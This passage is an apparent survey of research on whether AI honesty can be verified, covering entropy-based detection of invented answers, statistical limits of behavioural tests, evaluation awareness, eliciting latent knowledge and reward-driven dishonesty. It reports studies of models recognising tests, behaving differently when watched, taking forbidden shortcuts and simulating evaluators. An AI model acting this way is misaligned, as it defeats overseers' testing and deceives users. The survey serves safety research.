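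These theorems assume the detector has unlimited computing power. Limited computing power creates a separate obstacle. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that efficient filters outside a model cannot catch all harmful content.

### A study that may not exist

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that a supervisor who sees only a model's text can't reliably distinguish honest answers from plausible inventions, whatever the model's size or training. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?", asked in one world where the study exists and another where neither the study nor the researcher does.

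They call a model epistemically honest in a given world, with margin ε, if it answers correctly with probability at least 1 − ε when the question has an answer there, and abstains with probability at least 1 − ε when it does not. Their first theorem is that if ε is below one half, no model whose response depends only on the question can be epistemically honest in both worlds. With ε = 0.1, such a model would have to report the study's conclusion at least 90% of the time and abstain at least 90% of the time, which adds up to 180%.

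The arithmetic is right, but one model doesn't need to suit both worlds. Developers train a model in one world, and its weights depend on what people there have written. A model in world A may have been trained on the study and report it, while a model in world B may abstain, and each is then epistemically honest where it is used. The conflict returns only if we assume that the training data is the same in both worlds, perhaps because the study exists but the data omits it.

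In that case the model's problem is ignorance. Friedl and colleagues define honesty by comparing an answer with the agent's own beliefs, whereas Mason and Anand compare it with the state of the world. A model that has never come across the study and says so is honest in the ordinary sense, but in world A it fails Mason and Anand's test because it doesn't know the answer. The theorem shows that a model can't know what its data leaves open, but that has little to do with honesty. The theorem also doesn't involve a supervisor, so letting a supervisor see more than the text would not change the result.

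### When checking costs too much

In the second theorem, the model can consult documents, so it can respond differently in the two worlds. The theorem concerns whether training could teach it to do so. A supervisor rewards the model's answers but can do only a limited amount of checking. If checking an answer would exceed that limit, the supervisor sees only the question and the answer. Suppose the model gives a plausible conclusion for the Yamamoto study, and checking it would exceed the limit in either world. The supervisor sees the same thing in both worlds and gives the same reward, so the model's weights change in the same way. Mason and Anand conclude that no such training can produce a model that gives this answer in world A and abstains in world B.

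Much depends on how hard a statement is to check. Verifying an obscure laboratory finding may well exceed the supervisor's budget, but a search of a publication database will often settle whether a researcher published a paper in 2021. The budget also applies to each answer separately, so the supervisor can't skip checking most answers in order to audit a few random ones thoroughly.

The proof has a gap even where its assumptions hold. The model can behave differently in the two worlds even if an answer earns the same reward in both, because it sees different documents in each. From questions that are easy to check, it might learn to report a study when the documents contain it and to abstain otherwise, and then do the same with the Yamamoto question. It might not, but the theorem is supposed to rule this out. Mason and Anand verified their proofs with Lean, a program that checks mathematical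 arguments line by line, but the Lean version of this theorem proves only that the weight changes are equal. They acknowledge that the rest "follows informally".

They add that a chain of judges does no better than one judge if each judge sees only what the previous one passed on. This is correct, since information lost at one stage can't be recovered later.

The second theorem assumes a case in which the text carries no information about whether an answer is invented. Neither theorem shows that this is true of text in general, and experiments are needed to find out how common such cases are.

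### Confidence ratings and token entropy

Mason and Anand ran their main experiments on four small open models, with 4 to 8 billion weights each, from the OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families. When asked how confident they were, the models gave higher ratings to invented answers than to correct ones. The reported AUC was between 0.28 and 0.36, depending on the model.

The AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen invention, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. For example, a model might rate its confidence at 70, 80 and 90 for three correct answers and at 75 and 95 for two inventions. The correct answer has the higher rating in two of the six possible pairs (80 against 75, and 90 against 75), so the AUC is 0.33.

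Anyone who took such ratings at face value would do worse than chance, but someone who knew they were reversed could trust the less confident answers and get an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72. The ratings are text, so this result counts against Mason and Anand's statement that text carries no reliable signal. Even response length had an AUC of 0.63 in their tests. The reversal may not hold for other models or topics.

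Their preferred signal is token entropy. A token is a word or piece of a word, and before producing each one the model assigns a probability p to every token it might choose. The entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero if one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. For a birthday that the model knows, the entropy is close to zero. For one it has never seen, the total is about 8.5 bits, because the probability is spread over 365 dates. The finished sentence contains a single date in both cases, so a reader of the text can't see the difference.

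To test this, they asked each of four models 200 questions. Half had known answers, and half had none because they concerned invented people, events or citations, or things nobody could know, such as the future. Pooled over the four models, entropy separated the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones with an AUC of 0.757. A wrong answer to an answerable question still counts on the answerable side, and a proper refusal counts on the unanswerable side. The AUC therefore does not measure how well entropy detects false statements, and it is not directly comparable with the AUC for confidence ratings.

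A second test is closer to practical use. Without any checking, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. Mason and Anand supposed that someone could fully check 10%, 20% or 30% of the responses, and compared ways of choosing which to check. The first and last rows below are calculated from the 75.8% figure, assuming that a check always repairs a bad response.

| How the responses to check are chosen | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
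|---|---|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| Perfectly (calculated) | 85.8% | 95.8% | 100% |

Entropy beats length at every level, and achieves 40% to 46% of the possible improvement over random choice. This makes it useful for deciding which responses to check first, but it is far from a guarantee. The experiment's budget also differs in kind from the second theorem's. Each checked response gets a full check, however much work it takes, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's conditions.

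Entropy is also unreliable in some cases. Invented citations had lower entropy than real ones, probably because a model can produce the standard format fluently without recalling any paper. Looking up the citation is the obvious remedy. Mason and Anand contradict themselves about inventions in general. In one caption they describe plausible inventions as high in entropy, and in another they describe invented answers as low. They also note that "I don't know" is a low-entropy response, like a well-known fact, so entropy becomes a weaker signal as models learn to abstain.

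The researchers found some signal in five further models, the largest with 671 billion weights. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, although they had only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

### Training against the signal

Mason and Anand argue that entropy is hard to fake because it is a by-product of the computation that produces the answer, so changing it would make the answers worse. They leave open whether training that targets entropy could break the connection.

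Entropy can fail to distinguish a model's guesses from known facts, without any loss of accuracy. Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of someone it knows nothing about. It derives a date from the letters of the name by a fixed rule and puts nearly all its probability on that date. The entropy is close to zero, just as it is for a birthday the model knows. The guess is still right about once in 365 times, as a random guess would be, and the answers about known birthdays don't change.

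Pretraining counteracts this by pushing a base model toward calibration. Training that rewards only correct answers has no such effect, because a model that concentrates its guesses on one answer is right as often as a model that spreads them out. GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning suggests that later training can damage the connection. Mason and Anand tested existing models without training them further, so their experiment can't show how much training pressure the signal would survive.

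Karbasi and colleagues describe SelfCheckGPT, a method that needs only text. It asks a model the same question several times, on the theory that true answers stay the same while invented ones vary. This recovers some of the information about probabilities that is missing from a single response. But a model that follows the same fixed rule will give the same wrong birthday every time, so the method would not detect the error.

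Many outside verifiers can't choose between text and entropy. Early interfaces such as GPT-3's gave users token probabilities, but Mason and Anand report that interfaces for the most advanced models typically return only text. A verifier of such a model can still choose which questions to ask.

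## Can tests of behaviour establish that a model is honest?

A verifier who can choose the questions can put a model in situations where lying would give it an advantage, see what it does, and repeat this thousands of times. The MASK benchmark works this way, as do many of the tests companies run before releasing a model. How much a passing result proves about the model's honesty depends on how closely the tests resemble real use and whether the model can tell the two apart.

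### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a model lies in some unknown fraction p of situations, and testers try n situations picked independently. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% upper bound on p, we look for the value at which a perfect record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any larger p, a perfect record would be even less likely.

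After 10,000 tests without a lie, the upper bound on the rate of lying is 0.03%. That is reassuring about a single conversation, but much less so about a product used a billion times, where a rate of 0.03% would mean 300,000 lies. Lowering the bound to one lie in a billion uses would take three billion tests without a lie.

The calculation has the great advantage of needing no theory of how the model works. However, it does need testers who can recognise a lie, and tests drawn independently from the same mix of situations as real use. Ten thousand rewordings of 100 questions are closer to 100 tests than to 10,000, and the bound for 100 tests is 3%. If 1% of real uses are of a kind that no tester thought of, the tests give no information about them, and the model could lie in all ten million such uses in every billion.

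In principle, testers can deal with this problem by basing their tests on real conversations. But that only works if the model behaves the same way in a test as in a real conversation.

### When the model can recognise a test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) drops this last assumption. It defines an evaluation regime as a finite testing procedure, such as a benchmark, together with the interactions it can produce. A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal that is statistically related to whether it is being tested, such as a sentence announcing the test or a style of formatting that only testers use. The model doesn't have to understand anything to meet this definition. For example, a model that lies more often when a prompt is badly punctuated is evaluation-aware if testers punctuate better than users do.

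A hypothesis about the model is a full account of how it would behave in every possible interaction. The indistinguishability set contains all the hypotheses that predict the same test results with the same probabilities. Santos-Grueiro's theorem has three assumptions:

- the tests cover only a finite set of interactions;
- the hypotheses under consideration include some in which behaviour depends on the signal;
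- two of the hypotheses agree on everything the tests cover but differ elsewhere.

It follows that no test in that regime can show which of the two is true, however often the testers repeat it.

The conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption, because tests can't separate two hypotheses that agree on them. Evaluation awareness isn't needed. The threshold systems with t = 0.04 and t = 0.06 also agree on every query outside the gap, and they have no way to react to a test. The theorem is also about identifying a single hypothesis, which is more than a verifier of honesty needs to do, since two models might differ only in which poems they prefer. The result matters for honesty when one of the two models is honest and the other isn't.

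A verifier of threshold systems can estimate how often a system fails in real use by drawing queries at random from that use. Evaluation awareness defeats this statistical remedy. If a model reacts to signs of a test, more tests of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava regardless, while another takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed in 0.009% of runs and the second in 0.008%. In use, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.4%. Eight failures in 100,000 runs would normally justify a 95% upper bound of about 0.014% on the failure rate, but the second agent's failure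 rate in use was more than 3,000 times that.

For a second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro specially prepared a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model had to answer each prompt with one of two labels, a cautious one if its instructions announced a test and a permissive one if they announced ordinary use. On prompts it hadn't seen before, it chose correctly every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, only 459 of 2,880 replies (15.9%) were correct, and two-thirds contained no valid label.

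The detailed counts don't support Santos-Grueiro's interpretation of the drop from 100% to 15.9% as a change of policy in about 84% of cases. When the reworded instructions announced a test, the model gave the cautious label 458 times, the permissive label never, and an unusable reply 982 times. When they announced ordinary use, it gave the permissive label once. So the switch depended on the exact wording, and a tester who tried a few rewordings would have noticed that something was wrong. The demonstration does show that a language model can contain such a switch, which is all the second assumption requires. It doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce one.

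There is a positive result here as well. A model can't react to a test that it has no way of detecting. Let V be the largest possible difference between the probability of some behaviour in tests and its probability in use. Santos-Grueiro proves that

V ≤ √(2I),

where I is the amount of information, in natural-log units, that the model's observations carry about whether it is in a test. If tests and use look exactly alike, I is zero and so is V.

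A related bound that is easier to apply uses the accuracy of the best possible detector at telling tests from real use. If that detector works from everything the model sees and is right a fraction a of the time on equal numbers of tests and real uses, the failure rates in tests and in use can differ by at most 2a − 1. If it is right 55% of the time, the failure rate in use could be up to 10 percentage points higher than in the tests. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.03 percentage points would require the best detector to be right no more than 50.015% of the time.

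### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Sometimes testers can't reproduce the situation they are worried about, but they know what the agent is trying to achieve and how it behaved in training. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what follows from this. They assume that the agent has a model of how its decisions affect the world and takes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The agent is grounded in its training environment if, for every decision it could take there, its model gives the true probabilities of all observable results. Grounding does not determine what the agent believes about other environments.

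An observer then asks what the agent will do after some change in the environment. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because the agent would consider it inferior under every model that fits the training data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to maximise the number of patients who do well. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of them do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. The problem is to predict which treatment the AI will choose for people who are also taking a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure.

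Nothing changes for the 40% who would have had good blood pressure anyway. Treatment 1 helps all of them and treatment 0 helps half, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 0.2 across the whole population. The AI has never seen the other 60% with good blood pressure, so grounding doesn't limit its beliefs about how they would respond. It may believe that treatment 1 would help all of them and treatment 0 none, which adds 0.6 to the lead, or the reverse, which subtracts 0.6. The preference gap in favour of treatment 1 can therefore range from −0.4 to 0.8. The gap in favour of treatment 0 can be as low as −0.8, so an observer can't exclude either treatment.

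Bellot and colleagues confirm this by writing down two complete models that match the training data exactly. In one model, with the second drug, 80% of patients would do well on treatment 1 and 20% on treatment 0. In the other, 40% would do well on treatment 1 and 80% on treatment 0.

Their general theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision. In a simple case like this one, where outcomes are either good or bad and the agent has no further information about the patient, an observer can rule out decision d* if there is an alternative d with

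P_d(z, good) − P_d*(z, good) > 1 − P_d*(z).

Here z is the condition that the change imposes on everyone, and the subscript is the decision taken in training. In words, the alternative's lead among cases where the condition already held must be larger than the share of cases where it didn't. If 80% of patients had good blood pressure in training, and those who did well on treatment 1 made up 70% of all patients, against 40% for treatment 0, the lead would be 0.3. This is larger than the 0.2 share of patients without good blood pressure, so the AI would certainly choose treatment 1.

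If the decision doesn't affect the condition, this requirement can be met only when the condition held in more than half of cases, because the lead can't be larger than that share. In the medical example the share was 40%, so no pattern of results could have excluded a treatment. The same reasoning applies to honesty if we replace good blood pressure with "nobody is checking" and the treatment with a lie. If somebody was checking the agent's answers for most of its training, its behaviour during training can't rule out a lie when nobody is checking, unless the observer can assume more about how the agent thinks the world works.

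Still, the observer has learned something. Before seeing any behaviour, the preference gap could have been anything from −1 to 1, and now it lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Seeing the agent in several environments can narrow the range further. Bellot and colleagues also show how the range widens as the assumptions weaken:

| What the observer assumes about the medical AI | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
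|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs about training are exactly right | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy for health, which is satisfied in at least 90% of cases where the patient does well | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The proxy may have nothing to do with health | −1 | −1 |

The second row is an estimate from random sampling, and the paper's formula gives exact limits of −0.6 and −0.9. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not what, the range also returns to its full width, and no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision.

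Even an observer who knows the agent's goal can learn almost nothing about some of its beliefs from its behaviour. One such belief is whether its decision is fair, meaning that the same people would have done equally well if they had belonged to another group. If 70% of a group do well under the decision, the agent's behaviour is compatible with a belief that anywhere from none to all of its members would have done well in the other group.

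### When the goal is unknown too

In most of these results, the observer knows what the agent wants. The problem is much harder without that knowledge, as in the earlier example of the chess player who might be losing on purpose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a theorem about this difficulty for machines that learn what people want by watching them.

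A person's behaviour can be explained by two hidden things, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner p turns R into a policy π, a rule for what to do in each situation. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer is assumed to know π completely, so more data would not help. The observer's task is to find the right pair (p, R) among all those with p(R) = π.

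Every reward function is compatible with the person's observed policy π, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. So whatever a machine does to help the person, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

The natural reply is that simpler explanations are more likely, and that these trick planners should lose to the true explanation on those grounds. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. They then consider three absurd explanations of the same behaviour:

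- the person wants nothing and follows π by rote;
- the person is perfectly rational, and what they want in each situation is to do exactly what π prescribes;
- the person always picks the worst available action by their own standards, and what they most dislike is doing what π prescribes.

A short program can apply p to R to recover π from any pair that explains the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than π. Another short program can turn π into any of the three absurd pairs, so all three are within a small constant of the simplest possible explanation. Another pair, about as long as the true one, also produces the same behaviour because it reverses both what the person wants and how they plan, and the two reversals cancel out.

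The argument has two weaknesses. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps above are short, but how to define "reasonable" is an open problem. Second, a difference in length "within a small constant" can still matter. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit of program, so ten bits make a difference of about a thousand to one. However, the true explanation is not guaranteed to be the shorter one.

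The claim that the true pair is more complicated than the absurd ones is only a conjecture. It is supported by how detailed real biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of the planner would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and one person's answers may change with the order of the questions. This evidence is suggestive, but the sign-reversed rival is a more serious problem because it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

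One reply is that people work out each other's preferences all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a machine with a few of them built in (for example, that people are roughly rational) could learn the rest from data. Bellot and colleagues weren't responding to them, but their results show how such assumptions can help. Once the goal and the style of planning are fixed, behaviour narrows the possibilities to a range. Another reply is that the theorem covers only what observers can infer from behaviour. A person who follows a routine and one who weighs up rewards may act alike, but presumably different things are going on in their heads.

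The argument carries over to honesty if we replace the reward function with a set of beliefs and the planner with a rule for reporting them. On yes-or-no questions, an honest model gives the same answers as a model that holds the opposite beliefs and always lies. No test of behaviour can distinguish them, even with unlimited questions and perfect secrecy. The difference is harmless to someone who only reads the answers, because the answers are the same. Santos-Grueiro's pair is more worrying, because those two models start to behave differently once the tests are over.

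### Do current models notice tests?

How much this matters in practice depends on whether models can tell tests from real use and whether they behave differently when they do.

There is strong evidence that models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, a project of the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model questions such as whether a transcript seemed to come from a real person with a real problem. The AUC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each family of closed models (those whose weights are not public), the newest model did best. Given equal numbers of test and real transcripts, a detector with an AUC of 0.76 can be right at least 65% of the time, so a model's failure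 rates in tests and in use could differ by more than 30 percentage points. With an AUC of 0.89, the detector can be right at least 76% of the time, and the failure rates could differ by more than 50 points.

The scores measure ability. The models read finished transcripts and answered a direct question, so they might not have noticed anything on their own in the middle of a task. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming the model answers honestly, which they couldn't check. Their real-use transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

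Companies report signs that models recognise tests while taking them. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, the document that accompanies a new model, described the model's rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". The easiest way to measure this awareness is to count how often a model mentions being tested, which misses awareness that is not verbalized. By that count, Claude Opus 4.6 showed less awareness than its predecessor, but its system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, warns that the model could often recognise tests without mentioning them.

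A later measure uses signs of test awareness inside the model. For each transcript of an automated audit, a judge model rates whether these signs are connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such a connection in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the figure doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

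Some experiments measure how models' behaviour changes when they are told they are being tested or monitored. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The effect isn't limited to one company's models. A study of ten others, described in Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, found gaps in rule-following of about 5 to 50 percentage points between prompts that mentioned monitoring and prompts that ruled it out.

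Awareness of being tested doesn't always make models look better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 23% of real sessions. Their test results seem to have depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. The tests matched the real sessions only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

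These findings support the second assumption of Santos-Grueiro's theorem, that behaviour can depend on signs of a test, and undermine the assumption behind the 3/n bound. They don't establish the version of the third assumption in which a model is honest in every test and dishonest in use, because the models in these studies failed many tests.

Auditors can avoid alerting the model to a test by picking real conversations at random after they are over, since nobody has chosen them yet when the model answers. The 3/n bound then holds for all the conversations from which the auditors drew their sample. Replaying real conversations in a simulation works less well because a model can notice inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses, as Infobae reports from OpenAI. When auditors check real use, however, any failures have already reached users, and the auditors still have to recognise a lie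 when they read it.

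## Can training on feedback guarantee an honest model?

Besides testing a model, developers decide which answers to reward during training, and those rewards change its weights. If honest answers always received more reward than dishonest ones, training might produce an honest model without anyone having to catch it lying. But developers can only reward what they can check, which excludes the answers where they most need the model to be honest.

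### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates it for them. The AI's main component is a predictor, which takes a camera's view of the room and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video the model rates highest.

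This search can't distinguish a safe diamond from one that only looks safe, because some sequences of actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera and still produce a video that looks perfect. Extra cameras help only until the search finds a sequence that makes the diamond look safe on all of them.

Christiano and colleagues instead propose adding a "reporter" to the predictor, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the predictor correctly predicts that a camera will keep showing a diamond because someone has tampered with the camera, its internal computation presumably encodes, in some form, that tampering took place.

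The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and people can follow everything it does. They reward the reporter for each correct answer and hope it will still answer honestly when a stronger AI makes plans they can't follow.

Two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer. In easy cases the person is right, so the two reporters agree. If a robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is there.

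Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both use Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the human variable to match. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and infers the diamond's location as a person would.

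### Proposing strategies and breaking them

Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a situation where that strategy would produce a bad reporter. The situation must be possible but need not be likely, and the reporter's answer must be plainly wrong even though the model understands the question and has the information to answer it correctly. They use this worst-case standard because they fear a method that works on today's systems could fail on more capable ones with little warning.

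After the breaker defeats the obvious strategy with the human simulator, the builder tries to get better data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits one that an observer doesn't think to check. The observer will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer will lose marks. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough person, who would check all 100. This reporter gets full marks in training but misses any attack that relies on physics unknown to humans.

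The builder next proposes having AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that a network trained by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts its weights, may learn some things with far fewer resources than people would need, even with help. This matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more resources than training the vault's AI without a reporter.

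Finally, the builder suggests searching for the Bayes net that would give people the best predictions and having them adopt it. The breaker replies that the best net may have no variable corresponding to a diamond. People could then predict the video very well but could not tell whether the diamond was safe.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data isn't enough and that training also needs some way to favour the direct translator. They tried several penalties for this purpose and found counterexamples to those too. But these failures don't prove that every strategy fails. In 2021 they saw little reason to think the obstacle couldn't be overcome, and they hoped to be much closer by the end of 2022 to a solution or to a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

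### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues formalize the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are networks similar to Bayes nets. Circles represent facts about the world, squares represent an agent's decisions, and diamonds represent its utility, the quantity that training rewards. An arrow into a circle or diamond shows what that variable depends on, while an arrow into a square shows what the agent can observe when it decides.

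The main example is an agent that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question and a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so arrows run from all of these to its decision. Sunshine affects the measurements, so arrows run from sunshine to them, and the agent may be able to infer whether the sun was out. But no arrow runs from sunshine to the decision, because no instrument recorded sunshine.

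There is also no arrow from sunshine to the utility, because the developers can't observe sunshine either. They can reward an answer about the temperature if it matches the report, but they can't do this for sunshine, even though they want the agent's best guess.

The diagram also shows how a change in one part of the world, which Friedl and colleagues call a distributional shift, affects the rest. For example, the reports may start to come from a hotter country, where the average temperature is 20°C instead of 10°C, or the wind gauge may jam and always show "no wind". An agent is robustly capable if it adopts the policy that maximizes its utility under every shift. If the developers check its answers against another weather station, a robustly capable agent that learns about the jam will stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

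A training strategy consists of a utility that depends only on what the developers can observe, a procedure for collecting data, and a learning algorithm. To solve the problem, developers need a strategy that produces an agent that is both robustly capable and honest.

### When honest answers are also true

If developers could check every answer, they could reward honesty without knowing anything about the agent's beliefs. If a true answer earns 1 and a false one earns 0, the agent expects an answer y to earn P_A(Y = y | o), its own probability that y is true. By definition, the honest answer maximises this probability, so the agent does best by being honest, even when it is very unsure. Likewise, a football referee who earns a bonus for every call confirmed by video review does best to call what he believes.

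Friedl and colleagues show in Theorem 4.1 that honesty and truth can coincide. If the agent's observations leave only one answer with any chance of being right, and the agent is capable enough, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They showed that if an agent's expected utility is within δ of the best possible under every shift, the probabilities in its model of the world are off by at most a constant times δ. Friedl and colleagues use this to show that the agent gives the true answer a probability of at least 1 − Cδ, for some constant C. If Cδ is less than one half, the agent considers the true answer more likely than all the others together, so its best guess is correct.

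These conditions exclude many ordinary questions. For example, temperature, rainfall and wind speed rarely determine whether the sun was out. The theorem also requires that the agent's answer not affect anything else its utility depends on, which excludes an adviser whose reward depends on how its advice turns out.

The theorem also doesn't imply that capable agents will be honest. In early 2025 tests by Ren and colleagues, highly capable models usually got more than 70% of the facts right, but no model was honest in more than 46% of cases under pressure.

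### Evaluators who make mistakes

In practice, an evaluator decides which answers earn a reward, and evaluators make mistakes. In Friedl and colleagues' example, an agent learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether pieces of code are correct. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the engineer's verdict and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the verdict it expects from the engineer is an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator.

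Under Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.

For example, suppose the agent can recognise a kind of timing bug that the engineer overlooks 80% of the time. When the agent sees such a bug, its expected reward is 0.8 for answering "correct" and 0.2 for answering "incorrect", so the dishonest answer earns more on average. If the engineer overlooks the bug only 20% of the time, the honest answer earns more, even though a fifth of the labels are wrong. For yes-or-no questions, then, errors in the feedback make dishonesty the better strategy only if the agent can recognise situations in which the evaluator is usually wrong.

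An agent counts as honest here only if all its answers are honest, so one kind of overlooked bug makes it dishonest, even if it answers honestly about everything else.

The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that the agent is robustly capable. An agent trained on the engineer's labels might come to believe that code with the timing bug is correct, in which case its false answer would be honest. The proof rules this out using the result of Richens and Everitt, which applies only to agents that do well under every shift. Training covers only some shifts, so a real agent could pick up the engineer's false belief and still do perfectly in training.

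Trained models also don't always copy learnable mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) discusses earlier experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors. Copying every predictable error would have scored better, so these models were not robustly capable in the theorem's sense, and they were more accurate as a result.

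### Feedback without mistakes

Theorem 5.2, the main impossibility result, covers the case where all the feedback during training is correct. If the evaluator would still make mistakes in some situation outside training, and the training strategy is "indifferent" between agents that do perfectly in training, then the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator.

In the code example, the engineer labels only code that is easy to judge, and gets every label right:

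| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent's answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, easy to judge (in training) | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious bug (in training) | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Subtle bug (only in use) | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of matching the engineer's verdict. Throughout training, the same policies are best for both goals, which Friedl and colleagues call goal-environment ambiguity. A perfectly capable agent with the second goal does perfectly in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. When that agent later meets a subtle bug, it will answer "correct", because that is what the engineer would say.

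This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training and then competently pursues it in situations where it leads to bad results. Friedl and colleagues first prove a lemma about such failures in general, not only those involving honesty. It applies whenever two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour elsewhere.

Economists have designed auctions in which honesty is always the best strategy. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best by bidding exactly what the object is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer actually hands over the object and takes the money. A deployed model usually gets no reward for an honest answer, so its honesty depends on how training shaped it.

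### Does the theorem live up to the title?

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Friedl and colleagues, proves less than its title suggests. The abstract makes the weaker claim that no strategy using only feedback on behaviour produces an honest agent "with certainty", and the theorem covers only indifferent strategies.

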